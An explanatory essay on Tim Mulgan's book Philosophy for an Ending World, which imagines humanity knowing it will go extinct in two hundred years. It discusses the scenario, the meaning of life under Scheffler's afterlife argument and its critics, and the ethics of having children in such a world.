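# Tim Mulgan's Philosophy for an Ending World: ethics when human extinction is certain but two centuries away

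## What is the slowly ending world, and why imagine it?

*Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024) is a book by the philosopher Tim Mulgan, set in a future where humanity knows it will go extinct in two hundred years and cannot prevent it. Most of the book consists of imaginary debates and lectures by philosophers who live in this future, which Mulgan calls the slowly ending world. They discuss questions that philosophers argue about now: whether life has a meaning, whether there is a God, when it is permissible to have children, and what people owe to those who come after them.

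Mulgan is a professor of philosophy at the University of Auckland and the University of St Andrews. He wrote his Oxford doctoral thesis on what affluent people owe to distant strangers, and he works on obligations to future people and on the idea that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. In 2022 the Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, gave him its Humanities Aronui Medal. In a University of Auckland profile marking the award, *Life, the universe and everything* (2022), he said he imagines damaged or ending futures "to see our present values and priorities from the outside".

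### The broken world

The ending world is Mulgan's second invented future. The first comes from *Ethics for a Broken World* (2011), where climate change has left too few resources to meet everyone's basic needs. Stephen Nathanson noted in a review that, apart from a three-page preface, the whole book is the transcript of a course that an imaginary professor teaches perhaps fifty or a hundred years from now. The course covers the philosophy of the "affluent age", meaning the present. Its students have reason to be bitter because, as Alfred Archer pointed out in *Ethics For A Broken World by Tim Mulgan*, a review for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, people living today, not nature or the people of that future, broke their world and knew what their behaviour would do.

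The lectures remove an assumption. Affluent philosophers follow the liberal political philosopher John Rawls in assuming "favourable conditions", meaning a society rich enough to meet all basic needs without giving up basic liberties. In the abstract of a 2015 article on John Stuart Mill, Mulgan lists two further assumptions alongside this one: that things will go better for the next generation, and that favourable conditions will continue indefinitely.

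Robert Nozick's theory of property shows what happens when these assumptions fail. In his libertarian classic *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick held that people have a nearly absolute right to keep and trade what they have justly acquired. But he kept a version of John Locke's condition, the "Lockean proviso", that taking something unowned is just only if it leaves enough for others. The proviso hardly restricts anyone when land and water are plentiful, but it restricts a great deal when they are scarce. If "others" includes people not yet born, much of the affluent age's property fails Nozick's own test. Nathanson extended the point to Nozick's best-known example, in which basketball fans each freely pay a little to watch Wilt Chamberlain and so make him rich. Nozick used it to argue that voluntary transfers from a just starting point are just, whatever distribution they produce.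 Nathanson asked whether that still holds if the transfers produce a broken world.

The professor spends about fifty pages on Nozick, more than on anyone else. Nathanson observed that the book still contains little direct discussion of what present people owe to future ones. That question is one of the main subjects of Mulgan's 2024 book.

### An end in two hundred years

Mulgan was already using the new scenario in December 2019, when he presented it at the University of Southampton's *Philosophy for an Ending World Seminar*. He has described it in almost the same terms since. Humanity faces extinction that is unavoidable and imminent, but not immediate, and each of these conditions rules out an easy response.

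In the ending world, extinction is "unavoidable", meaning that people can neither prevent it nor escape it. Writers on existential risk, such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, ask how to lower the chance that humanity dies out, but in this scenario nothing can lower it. Escape must also be impossible, because if a ship could carry a few thousand people to another star, humanity would survive and the scenario would instead be about who gets a place on board.

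Extinction is imminent in the ending world, so people there cannot be indifferent to it. Most people today who think about it already accept that humanity will not last forever, but this doesn't affect their plans because they expect the end to be millions of years away. In the ending world it is two hundred years away, or about seven generations. Somebody founding a university or planting an oak wood there can name the date after which nobody will use it.

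Because the extinction is not immediate, panic is a poor guide to how to live. People who hear the news will die ordinary deaths long before the end, and so will their children. Courts and schools will keep running. The delay distinguishes this scenario from the best-known doomsday case in recent philosophy, Samuel Scheffler's, in which the world ends shortly after one's own death. It also means that most of the people the extinction will affect do not exist yet, and those alive now decide whether they ever will.

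The broken world has no such deadline. Life there gets harder, and in an account published by the Club of Amsterdam (2010) each generation is worse off than the last, but humanity may go on, and that possibility affects what its people can justify. Nathanson described their harshest institution, a "survival lottery" that selects some people to die so that the population fits the available food and water. One defence of the lottery is that the community will still exist in the years to come. In the last decades of the ending world, a similar lottery could help some people already alive to live longer, but it could not prevent extinction. Mulgan's three conditions also set no level of resources, so an ending world, unlike the broken world, might be comfortable until its final years.

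It is less clear who is to blame than in Mulgan's 2011 book, Ethics for a Broken World. The title of the second debate refers to a "post-cataclysm world" and that of the sixth lecture to "post-cataclysm utopias", which implies that the speakers live after one disaster and before extinction. The publisher's description identifies neither the cataclysm nor the cause of the coming extinction. If people alive today caused the extinction, the speakers have reason to be angry at them, as the broken world's students are. If the cause comes from outer space, the speakers have no one to blame for it, though they may still have older grievances, since the rectification of historical injustice is one of the book's topics.

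### Philosophy in costume

Oxford University Press published the book in April 2024. It opens with a prologue, an introduction and a cast of characters, followed by two debates, on pessimism and on religion. Six lectures then cover the need for ties with earlier and later generations, the ethics of having children (in three lectures), moral progress, and the design of utopias. The book ends with a third debate, on virtual and digital futures, and a conclusion called "Lessons from an Ending World".

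Mulgan explores the scenario through fictional characters who live in it. Readers who look at extinction from outside tend to ask how bad it would be and how to stop it. The characters cannot stop it, but they still have to teach classes and decide whether to raise children, so they need conclusions a person could live by. According to its abstract, *Philosophy for an ending world* also has a moral aim, which is to explore how present people might justify themselves to those who could inherit such a future. That kind of justification needs someone who can refuse to accept it, and fiction provides that person.

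Fiction does not make the characters' judgments reliable. In the abstract of another 2015 paper on PhilPeople, "Theory and Intuition in a Broken World", Mulgan argued that moral intuitions about possible futures are much less trustworthy than intuitions about familiar present-day situations. This is a reason to build a future slowly and in detail before judging it, instead of relying on a gut reaction to a two-line description, and to be careful with what the characters find obvious, because an author from the affluent age invented them all. Archer thought the 2011 book aimed neither to give a definitive answer nor to investigate how future people will actually think. On that reading, a character's opinion is a prompt for thought, and the reader still has to check the argument behind it.

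Another drawback is that no character is a safe guide to what Mulgan believes. In the eleventh lecture of *Ethics for a Broken World*, three students disagree about rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone internalised them. Nathanson found that neither Mulgan nor the professor settles the dispute, and that the book does not endorse utilitarianism in general. But on the University of St Andrews' page *Prof Tim Mulgan*, Mulgan argues in his own voice that utilitarianism copes with a broken world, and that individual rights and national boundaries become untenable there as barriers against its demands. A reader of the lectures alone would have to guess at this. Likewise, when a speaker in the first debate of *Philosophy for an Ending World* defends pessimism, readers can infer only that Mulgan thinks pessimism deserves a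 hearing.

### Could anyone know?

Mulgan also writes about the ending world in his own voice, in a chapter that shares the book's title, *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), and appeared in a Cambridge University Press collection on justice between generations. He says the slowly ending world is worth imagining because it is both an interesting thought experiment and a credible possible future. He aims only to motivate the exploration, and defends no particular conclusions about what the philosophy of an ending world should be.

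The scenario leaves daily life in place and removes only the long-term future, so anything that then seems pointless must have depended on that future. The scenario doesn't have to be likely to show this, just as ethicists can use trolley problems without knowing how often trolleys run away. It is also a hard test for one of Mulgan's own views, because it cuts short the human future that the view relies on. In the Auckland profile, he asked what could motivate present people to make sacrifices for future ones, and tentatively answered that people need the human future to link their own lives to the purpose of the universe.

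Credibility matters because the book also defends a demand on people alive now. According to its abstract, they have an obligation to start projects lasting many generations that will change inherited values so that they still make sense at humanity's end. It would be odd to spend effort preparing descendants for a world that could never exist.

The ending world requires people to find out, two hundred years ahead, both that the end is coming and that no effort will stop it. Extinction within two centuries is not enough, because a plague that killed everyone without warning in 2224 would leave the philosophers of 2100 about as uncertain as those of today. Mulgan assumes this knowledge from the start, opening his abstract for the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2024) with the words "Suppose we knew".

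It is easier to know that a disaster is coming than to know that it is unavoidable. Astronomers can calculate some orbits a long way ahead, but nobody has a good record of predicting what engineers will be unable to do for two centuries. An astronomer of 1824 who worked out that a comet would hit the Earth in 2024 would have called the collision unavoidable, yet in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Novelists face the same difficulty. In Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930; Standard Ebooks edition), a far-future humanity learns that a cosmic storm will make its whole region of space uninhabitable. They can move their planet, but not fast enough to escape. Even so, the narrator says only that life will "probably" be impossible within thirty thousand years.

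A defender of the scenario could assume only that everybody believes humanity has two centuries left, rather than that they know it. This seems to be enough for questions about meaning, because people would feel the same pull towards despair, and need the same consolations, whether or not the belief was true.

Near-certainty of extinction is not quite enough for questions about what to do, partly because small chances of survival can still matter. Suppose the people of the ending world are 99 per cent sure that it will end, and that a future in which humanity survived would contain ten thousand times as much value as the remaining two centuries. A project that raised the odds of survival by a tenth of a percentage point would then have ten times the expected value of everything else those centuries could hold. Anyone who reasons by expected value would put all available effort into rescue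 and leave the debates about how to end well for later. The people in Mulgan's scenario must therefore believe that nothing they try will help at all.

The other difficulty is that the belief can be self-fulfilling. If people stop having children because they expect the end, and their astronomers are wrong, they will cause the extinction themselves. A generation deciding whether to have children therefore needs good evidence that the end is coming, even if everyone already agrees that it is.

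The ending world is still credible, but these doubts limit what Mulgan can claim on the basis of it. People today need only think there is a real chance that some later generation will have strong evidence that humanity is doomed and no promising way to prevent it, even if no one ever knows this in the strict sense. That is plausible enough to take seriously, but how much preparation it justifies is a separate question. The answer depends partly on whether the same preparation would also help descendants whose world does not end.

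### Reception

Reviewers had already assessed the method as it appeared in the 2011 book, which Laura Valentini (2013) reviewed in *Mind*. Nathanson called the book extraordinary and attributed much of its force to the shift in perspective, in which readers see their own time from a particular place that differs from it but is causally connected to it. The ending world may have less of this force, because readers can feel more strongly accused by the victims of climate change than by the victims of an unspecified catastrophe.

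Mulgan presented the new book to other philosophers before and after it came out, in an online lecture at Lingnan University in Hong Kong and at the Oxford seminar in autumn 2024. Claudia Blöser (2025), a philosopher at the University of Cologne, reviewed it in *Utilitas*, a journal of utilitarian studies, in June 2025.

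## Can life keep its meaning when humanity's end is certain?

Mulgan's book opens with debates on pessimism and religion, and both raise the question of how much of what people value depends on others living after them. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, wrote the best-known recent work on that question, and Mulgan cites it in the chapter that shares his book's title.

### Scheffler's two cases

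Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asked his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He used "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. He doubted that anyone would be indifferent to the asteroid, even though it would not shorten their own life, and he thought they would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher would have reason to stop, both because the cure may be decades away and because even a cure found tomorrow would help patients only briefly.

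The asteroid would also kill everyone's surviving children and friends, so the dismay might only be grief for them. To rule this out, Scheffler borrowed a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive will die at a normal age, leaving no one behind. James imagined widespread apathy, in which even sex lost its appeal, and Scheffler found the general picture plausible. He concluded that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival, because people pursue their projects cheerfully despite knowing that they will die, but would struggle to do so if they knew that humanity was about to die out.

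Scheffler allowed some exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly board would matter as much as before, because it only ever mattered within the game. Work that sustains a tradition or a nation is more vulnerable, as is artistic and scholarly work, which is usually meant for an audience.

This is a conjecture about how people would feel, and their feelings could be mistaken. Scheffler responded by imagining a powerful being who offers either to restore humanity's future or to give people a drug that makes them falsely believe in it. Hardly anyone would think the drug just as good. This suggests that people think the value of their activities depends on humanity actually having a future, though it does not prove them right. Scheffler thought they would clearly be right about cancer research,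 but he was less certain that a historian would be right to lose heart over a study of Bulgarian military history.

### Two more centuries of births

In the ending world, births can continue for most of the two hundred years, which removes much of what makes Scheffler's cases so bleak. People who hear the news need not grieve for their children or grandchildren, who can live out their lives. A cure for cancer found in year 60 could help patients for 140 years. A novelist could hope to be read for two centuries, longer than most novels are read. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 13*, wondered whether football fans could care who won the FA Cup if only a few seasons remained, but the ending world would have about two hundred.

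Humanity's future does lose its open-endedness. Scheffler discussed Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler inferred that people don't need humanity to be immortal, only to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their own deaths. The first generation in the ending world may get a healthy period, but one of exact rather than indefinite length. Scheffler suspected that an end billions of years away doesn't trouble people because they can't grasp that much time. That explanation wouldn't apply to two centuries, which anyone can grasp.

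Later generations also grow up knowing that humanity will end. Scheffler doubted that this would help. He guessed that a last generation who had always known would lack confidence in their activities from the start. But Altshuler argues in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that human projects are already adaptations to mortality. Because people know roughly how long they have, they choose work that fits into a lifetime or that someone else can carry on. Immortals who suddenly became mortal might find all their projects ruined, but ordinary mortals are not in that position. If Altshuler is right, people raised in the ending world could adapt to humanity's end as people already adapt to their own deaths.

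This adaptation gets harder as the date approaches, because the ending world eventually becomes one of Scheffler's cases. Someone living in year 190 has almost no posterity. If the meaning of each generation's lives depends on the meaning of later ones, a loss of meaning in the last generations could affect all the earlier ones too.

### The Ponzi scheme

Mark Johnston made this objection in a 2014 Boston Review essay on Scheffler's book. He first argued that humanity's mere survival would not be enough to give present lives their point. If future humans were docile food for aliens, or did nothing but appear on reality shows, that would be about as demoralising as extinction. So anyone who thinks worthwhile lives need a human future should also think that this future must contain worthwhile lives.

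If humanity's end is certain, no generation can meet that condition. For illustration, if the two hundred years contain eight generations of 25 years each, generation 8 fails because it has no successors. Generation 7 fails because its only successors are generation 8, who have failed themselves. Generation 6 fails because it can look forward only to 7 and 8. The same reasoning applies back to generation 1, and then to people alive today and everyone before them, because they depended on the same chain. A longer future wouldn't help, since any finite chain has a last link. Johnston compared this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with the money of later ones and collapses when the newcomers run out.

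Johnston took this as a reason to reject the condition, and he did not think everyone's life is worthless. Eating, talking with friends, making love and listening to stories bring a joy that is worth having even if no later generation exists. So does helping someone in distress now. He thought even people in the last days could be thankful for the good that human lives have contained, as some people are when they are dying.

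Kauppinen (2014), in *Flourishing and Finitude*, found this a little shallow and tried to keep more of Scheffler's view. He proposed that future-directed activities need a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later people, whether or not those people flourish. He also gave each activity a "meaning horizon", beyond which further generations add nothing to its significance. To show that making a difference is what counts, he imagined a catastrophe that destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies, who are raised by friendly animals. Their descendants might build a splendid civilisation, but it would owe nothing to ours, and Kauppinen thought this prospect would be nearly as demoralising as doomsday.

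On this account the last generation suffers a real loss, but not all of that loss carries over to earlier generations. Generation 7 can still do something for generation 8, even if generation 8 does not fully flourish. The table applies the rival conditions to the eight generations and covers only meaning that depends on the future. For Kauppinen's view, it uses a horizon of three generations, each counting equally, which is a simplification he does not make.

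| Generation | Years | Later people must exist | Later people must flourish | Kauppinen's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0–125 | kept | lost | all kept |
| 6 | 125–150 | kept | lost | two thirds kept |
| 7 | 150–175 | kept | lost | one third kept |
| 8 | 175–200 | lost | lost | none kept |

Much depends on how far away the end is. Kauppinen remarked that learning humanity will end in 3,000 years would not affect his own commitments, but the ending world has only 200. If some activities have horizons as long as 3,000 years, even generation 1 loses something. He thought the very last generation would probably do best to enjoy the pleasures of the moment.

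### Would despair be a mistake?

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, whose replies to Scheffler appear in the same volume as his lectures, thought he had overstated the damage. Wolf granted that the news would be disorienting. But according to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she saw no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". Scheffler's arguments suggest that Alvy would have a point if the world were going to end soon after his death. Wolf thought he should still do his homework, because he would have decades in which to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Her claim is about how people ought to react, so evidence that most would despair does not refute it.

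Frankfurt appealed to things that people value for their own sake. A painter may find it very satisfying to produce a fine picture even if people will have only thirty days to admire it before doomsday. Altshuler replied that someone can think an activity valuable and still be unable to bring himself to do it. He pictured Frankfurt alone with a quill and a scroll on an island that will sink after his death, and doubted that he would write a response to Scheffler. But on the island Frankfurt lacks contemporaries as well as posterity. Altshuler anticipated this objection and answered that artists also want approval that lasts, so that they can tell good work from a fad. In the ending world, there is plenty of time for generation 1's work to win lasting approval.

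Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* gives an example that works even for generation 8. An artist is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and no photographs will be taken. She then learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so it is hard to see why it should now be worth less. Timmerman adds that people could replace lost projects with equally meaningful ones, though they might still be right to lament the end of humanity.

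These replies seem more convincing than Scheffler's conjecture in the case of the ice sculpture, but less convincing in the case of a woman who has spent thirty years on cancer research.

Few people can replace their life's work at fifty. Someone who had learned to care about Timmerman's substitutes as a child would find them easier to take up.

### Benatar and cosmic meaning

The South African philosopher David Benatar raises a complaint that no substitute project could resolve. In *The Human Predicament* (2017), he accepts that a life can have meaning for other individuals or a community, and occasionally for humanity as a whole. But he denies that any life has cosmic meaning, because the universe has no purpose for human beings and nothing they do affects it on the largest scale. He thinks it reasonable to regret this, even though no one can change it. The ending world's philosophers also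 have to face his separate argument against having children.

One standard reply, from Thomas Nagel, is that if nothing people do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning that future fact doesn't matter now either. Benatar can answer that people want their lives to matter from the widest point of view, and that a desire can be reasonable even when nothing will satisfy it.

The ending world does not strengthen Benatar's argument that human life has no cosmic meaning, because that argument applies equally whether humanity lasts two hundred years or two hundred million. But the deadline does reduce the widest kind of meaning that Benatar allows, since a discovery that might have helped a thousand generations will now help eight at most. Pessimists therefore have a better case in the ending world than they do today, but for reasons closer to Scheffler's than to Benatar's.

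### A purpose without people in it

The reviewer of *Death and the Afterlife* complained that Scheffler and his critics had left out religious thought, even though much biblical teaching assumes that human life might end soon or at an unknown hour. People in the ending world who believe in personal survival after death can draw on that belief. Scheffler himself conceded that such believers might find extinction much less threatening. He listed what people have hoped an afterlife would bring, including survival, reunion with loved ones, justice, an explanation of suffering, and assurance that their lives have a larger purpose.

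Mulgan's earlier position offers much less. In *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) he defended ananthropocentric purposivism, the view that the universe has a purpose that does not involve humans. In a review of the book, Forrest (2017) explains that Mulgan argues against both atheism and belief in a benevolent God. Mulgan leaves open whether there is literally a God, and claims only that it is *as if* there were a God with a good purpose that has nothing to do with us. He takes the traditional arguments for God, such as those from the existence and order of the universe, as evidence of a purpose, and the traditional arguments against God, such as those from suffering and the size of the universe, as evidence that the purpose is not about humans.

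This view rules out any promise of survival, reunion or justice, which are among the hopes on Scheffler's list. It does offer a bleak explanation of extinction, since nothing in the purpose of the universe required humanity to last. It therefore avoids a problem for believers in a loving God, who have to explain why that God would let humanity die out on a known date.

The view might also console some people, who could find comfort in contemplating a good that is not theirs, as an astronomer can love a galaxy that does nothing for anyone on Earth. Spinoza, whom Johnston praised for his idea of joy in understanding God or Nature, held that a person who loves God cannot try to make God love them in return. But that comfort suits a philosophical temperament, and parents in generation 8 may want more. The view also doesn't help people contribute to the universe's purpose, because the link Mulgan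 tentatively proposed between their lives and that purpose depended on the human future. On this view, Benatar is wrong that the universe has no purpose but mostly right about the insignificance of human lives.

### Changing what people inherit

If life's meaning does not come from the cosmos, it has to come from other people. Ernest Partridge, whom Trisel (2004) quotes, held that people have a "basic need" to further communities, ideals and causes that they hope will outlast them. Multigenerationalism, the subject of the first lecture in Mulgan's book, starts from the similar idea that people need ties and projects that connect them with earlier and later generations. Generation 8 cannot have such connections with later generations, but it can still connect with earlier ones, for example by performing old music or finishing something its great-grandparents began.

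Finishing something is very different from having it cut off. This difference helps to make sense of the main proposal of *Philosophy for an ending world*, that people are obliged to reshape inherited values over many generations to suit humanity's end. The proposal fits a question that Mulgan (2017) had already put at the centre of his ethics in *How should utilitarians think about the future?*: "What moral code should we teach the next generation?" People in the ending world could ask it about seven times, once as each generation raises the next.

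In an invented example from medicine, generation 1 honours researchers who discover cures, and teaches its children to honour them too. By generation 4, teachers give equal honour to doctors who perfect existing treatments. Generation 8 inherits a tradition in which the best thing a doctor can do is care for current patients. No one has had to give up a lifetime's ambition, because each generation grew up with slightly different ambitions from the one before.

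The change has to be slow because valuing something involves emotions that develop over an upbringing, as well as beliefs that an argument can change quickly. For Scheffler, to value something is to believe it worthwhile, to feel pride or grief at how it fares, and to see reasons to act for its sake.

Such a project would also avoid Johnston's regress. Generation 7's efforts have a point if they help generation 8 to live well, and generation 8 can live well on goods that don't depend on a generation 9. But earlier generations might lack a motive to contribute. Johnston observed that a self-interested person might need humanity to continue for only a few generations after their own death, so generation 1 could find its life perfectly meaningful while doing nothing for generation 8. That may be why Mulgan presents the project as an obligation.

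Scheffler described traditions as a way to preserve what people value, and hoped that later people would share those values. He would probably worry that the more thoroughly a tradition changes, the less its founders could see it as theirs. If generation 8 keeps only the word "medicine", it has lost the tie to the past that was supposed to sustain it.

### Radical hope and the Crow

Mulgan's companion chapter, *Philosophy for an ending world*, cites Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006), a philosophical study of the Crow, a Native American people of the northern Plains whose values stopped making sense within a lifetime. Crow men won honour by "counting coup", for instance by striking an armed enemy with a stick and getting away. By the late 1880s the buffalo had gone, the Crow lived on a reservation, and the United States government had stopped war between tribes. A man could still own a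 coup-stick, but nothing he did with it could count as a coup. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said of this time, "After this nothing happened." Lear took him to mean that the Crow had lost the concepts they used to understand anything as an achievement.

As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished into the ground, that spotted cattle took their place, and that a storm flattened every tree in a forest except the one where a chickadee lived. The elders read the dream as advice to listen and learn from others, as the chickadee did. Plenty Coups urged his people to get an education and allied them with the United States, and they kept part of their land. Lear called his attitude radical hope, meaning hope for a good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand. Thaler (2023) stresses in *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope* that this kind of hope rules out any positive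 picture of the good to come.

Mulgan faces a similar difficulty. According to the book's abstract, his central question is whether people today could prepare their descendants to live well in an ending world when they cannot picture a good life there themselves. The Crow show that people can act sensibly for descendants whose lives they cannot picture, but they are weaker evidence that doing so works. Other peoples hoped as much and lost more, and an admirer of Plenty Coups can still think that the Crow should never have had to adapt. The Crow also had an open future in which their grandchildren could keep working out what a good Crow life might be, whereas in the ending world the generations who most need new values have the least time to discover them.

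### Preparing for a life that no one can picture

Parents often prepare children for lives they cannot foresee. A farmer in 1900 who taught a daughter to read and to keep her word prepared her for jobs that did not yet exist. People in the ending world could most safely pass on general abilities like these, along with practices that are immediately rewarding, such as singing together or caring for the sick. They could also teach what Mulgan calls moral imaginativeness, roughly the ability to take seriously ways of living and valuing other than one's own. A generation with that ability could correct its ancestors' mistakes.

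Anything more specific is risky. If each of the seven handovers had a 90 per cent chance of preserving a particular value, generation 8 would have about a 48 per cent chance of receiving it intact (0.9⁷). The 90 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why a detailed plan for the last generation's ethics would be unlikely to reach it. Generation 1 also could not check the result. Scheffler warned that people cannot even assume they know what a good life would be in a world without a human future.

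A critic may say that the whole project only trains people to be content with less. Scheffler's drug gives a way to tell values that suit humanity's end from mere contentment. The drug works by making people believe something false, so it would fail on anyone who knew the facts. People must still be able to hold a suitable value when they fully know the date. The joy of singing with friends and care for a dying patient both pass this test. A generation's cheerfulness would fail it if it depended on teachers having hidden the date.

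Some of this preparation could also do harm if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Teaching children not to care about posterity could do a great deal of harm, because people who don't care whether humanity survives have little reason to watch for the next asteroid. Teaching them to sing or to care for the sick would do none. Present people don't know whether any of their descendants will live in an ending world, so they would do better to add values that don't depend on humanity having a future than to remove the ones that do.

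## May people in an ending world have children?

*Philosophy for an Ending World* covers procreative ethics, the study of when it is permissible to create new people. The book draws on David Benatar, Elizabeth Harman, Melinda Roberts and Rivka Weinberg, who disagree about what can be wrong with creating someone. It also draws on Mulgan's own theory, collective consequentialism, which starts from the moral code that a whole group should adopt or teach.

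People in the ending world cannot avoid having a last generation, but they can affect when it is born and how large it is. Suppose people normally live to 80 and the catastrophe kills everyone at once in year 200. A child born in year 10 dies of old age in year 90. Anyone born after year 120 dies early, and a child born in year 190 dies at ten.

### Harm without a better alternative

A child born in year 190 will live only ten years, but its parents could not have given it a longer life. If they had conceived years earlier, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. This child's only alternative was never to exist, so if its ten years are happy, it is hard to say that it is worse off or that its parents harmed it. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It affects whole societies too, because any large change in policy alters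 who meets whom, and so who is born.

Harman drops the comparison in "Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?" (2004). She argues that an action harms someone if it causes them pain, early death or bodily damage, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Benefits to the same person can sometimes justify the harm, but not when the alternative would have provided similar benefits without similar harm.

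If a couple who could have a child in year 120 wait until year 140, their child may have a good life but will die at 60, when the world ends. On Harman's account, the couple cannot defend the delay by pointing to the good things in that life, because a child born in year 120 would have had them too and lived twenty years longer. A young couple in year 190 could not have had a child decades earlier, so they can appeal to these benefits, but they have to weigh them against the child's death at ten.

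### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist. For a person who exists, he says, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If the person never exists, the absence of their pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over any life that contains some pain, and no disadvantage.

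He supports this by arguing that it would explain other judgments. People regret the suffering of strangers in a distant country, but they do not feel sorry for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Critics can accept that judgment and still resist his conclusion by saying that absent pain is merely not bad, just as absent pleasure is merely not good. A happy life would then compare well with no life at all.

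If Benatar is right, it is wrong to create either child, though the one born in year 190 probably has the stronger complaint. The ending world weakens one objection to his anti-natalism, the view that creating new people is always or almost always wrong. Many people reject this view because it would lead to human extinction. In the ending world humanity will die out anyway, so anti-natalism would only bring extinction about a century sooner.

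In *The Philosophy To End All Philosophy*, on the Blog of the APA, Matti Häyry and Amanda Sukenick add a dilemma for parents. If a family line continues, they argue, someone in it will eventually have a truly miserable life. They compare this to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the suffering of one child. Parents can prevent the misery by teaching their children not to have children, but this denies the children a purpose that the parents themselves enjoyed. Ordinarily a parent can hope that the misery is far off or will never come. In the ending world, everyone knows that any family line that continues to year 200 will end then, with people who die early.

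### Losses that count and losses that don't

Many philosophers who reject Benatar's asymmetry accept a more modest one, which Jeff McMahan named and then questioned. On this view, it is wrong, other things being equal, to create a miserable child, but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy one. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends this by distinguishing two kinds of loss. A person suffers a loss whenever things go worse for them than they would have in another available future. The loss counts morally if the person exists, as when they are hit by a car, but a loss that consists in never existing does not count against the future in which they never exist. Roberts does not think that merely possible people are unimportant, only that some of their losses do not count.

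In McMahan's objection, we could populate a distant planet with a vast number of people. Most would have good lives, but it is statistically certain that some would be miserable. If the misery counts against the plan and the happiness doesn't count for it, populating the planet seems wrong, which is hard to believe. Roberts replies that we should consider the choice from the standpoint of each possible person. Each has a small chance of a miserable life and a much larger chance of a very good one, and parents may take a gamble like that for an existing child. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, also draws on his own paper arguing that the modest asymmetry does not support anti-natalism.

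The reply works well for a child born in year 10, whose prospects may be as good as most people's today. It applies less easily to a child born in year 190, who is certain to die at ten rather than merely at risk of dying young. Roberts's account may still permit the birth. If no available future would give this child more than ten years, dying at ten is not a loss in Roberts's sense. The answer then depends on whether those years are likely to be worth living and whether the parents make them as good as they can. Harman would count the early death against the parents either way.

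### What parents could accept for themselves

Weinberg treats having a child as imposing a risk on someone else, because any life might go badly and no one can ask the child first. In *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2015) she proposes two principles. The Motivation Restriction requires parents to have a child because they want and intend to raise, love and nurture it. Procreative Balance permits them to impose a risk on the child only if it would not be irrational for them to accept the same risk in their own birth, in exchange for being allowed to have children on those terms. Parents applying this test must assume that they will exist, so they cannot defend a terrible life by saying that it is better than never existing.

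In year 10 the test is easy to pass, because the child faces only ordinary risks and the sadness of knowing that humanity will end. In year 190 the parents would have to accept dying at ten in exchange for permission to have children, though a person who dies at ten can never use that permission.

The cases in between are harder. A child born in year 130 can live to 70, but if they have a child at 30, that child will die at 40. Suppose this is too short a life, so the person born in year 130 ought to remain childless. Their parents still pass Weinberg's test, since it would not be irrational to accept seventy good years without children. The test therefore avoids a regress like Johnston's, in which the failure of the last generation spreads back to the first.

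The table applies the four views to the two births. The verdicts are inferences from each view.

| View | Child born in year 10 | Child born in year 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Benatar's asymmetry | Wrong | Wrong |
| Harman's account of harm | Permissible if the benefits justify the ordinary harms of life | Early death counts heavily against it |
| Loss distinction | Permissible if the child has good prospects | Permissible if ten years are likely to be worth living |
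| Weinberg's principles | Permissible for parents who want to raise the child | Impermissible |

### Choosing a code instead of a child

A couple can apply any of the four views on its own, but in the ending world, whether having a child is a good idea depends on how many other couples have children. If nobody else does, a child born in year 100 will have no friends growing up and no doctors in old age.

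In *Utilitarianism* (2020), Mulgan distinguishes act utilitarians, who assess each person's act directly by its consequences, from rule consequentialists, who first ask which code of rules would have the best consequences and then use that code to assess acts. In Mulgan's version of rule consequentialism, the question is which moral code we, as a group, should teach the next generation. We answer it by comparing the results of teaching different codes to everybody, including the burdens of teaching them and the ways people will misunderstand or ignore them. An act is right if the best code calls for it.

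Rule consequentialism helps with the non-identity problem. In *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, Mulgan argues that rule consequentialists can keep Parfit's view that it makes no difference whether a worse outcome befalls the same people or different ones, and still accommodate the intuition that morality is about how acts affect particular people. Rule consequentialists judge moral codes by how well things go overall, but a good code may still teach parents to care specially about the children they actually have.

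Collective consequentialists also have a good argument for reproductive freedom in normal times. McMahan worried that if our reason to create happy people is strong enough to explain why extinction is so bad, it would also oblige us to have children more often than most of us will accept. A moral code doesn't need to impose that duty to produce a next generation, because enough people want children anyway. Reluctant parents also tend to be bad parents. In *Future People* (2006), Mulgan defended roughly this kind of freedom, provided parents are reasonably sure their child's life will go well enough.

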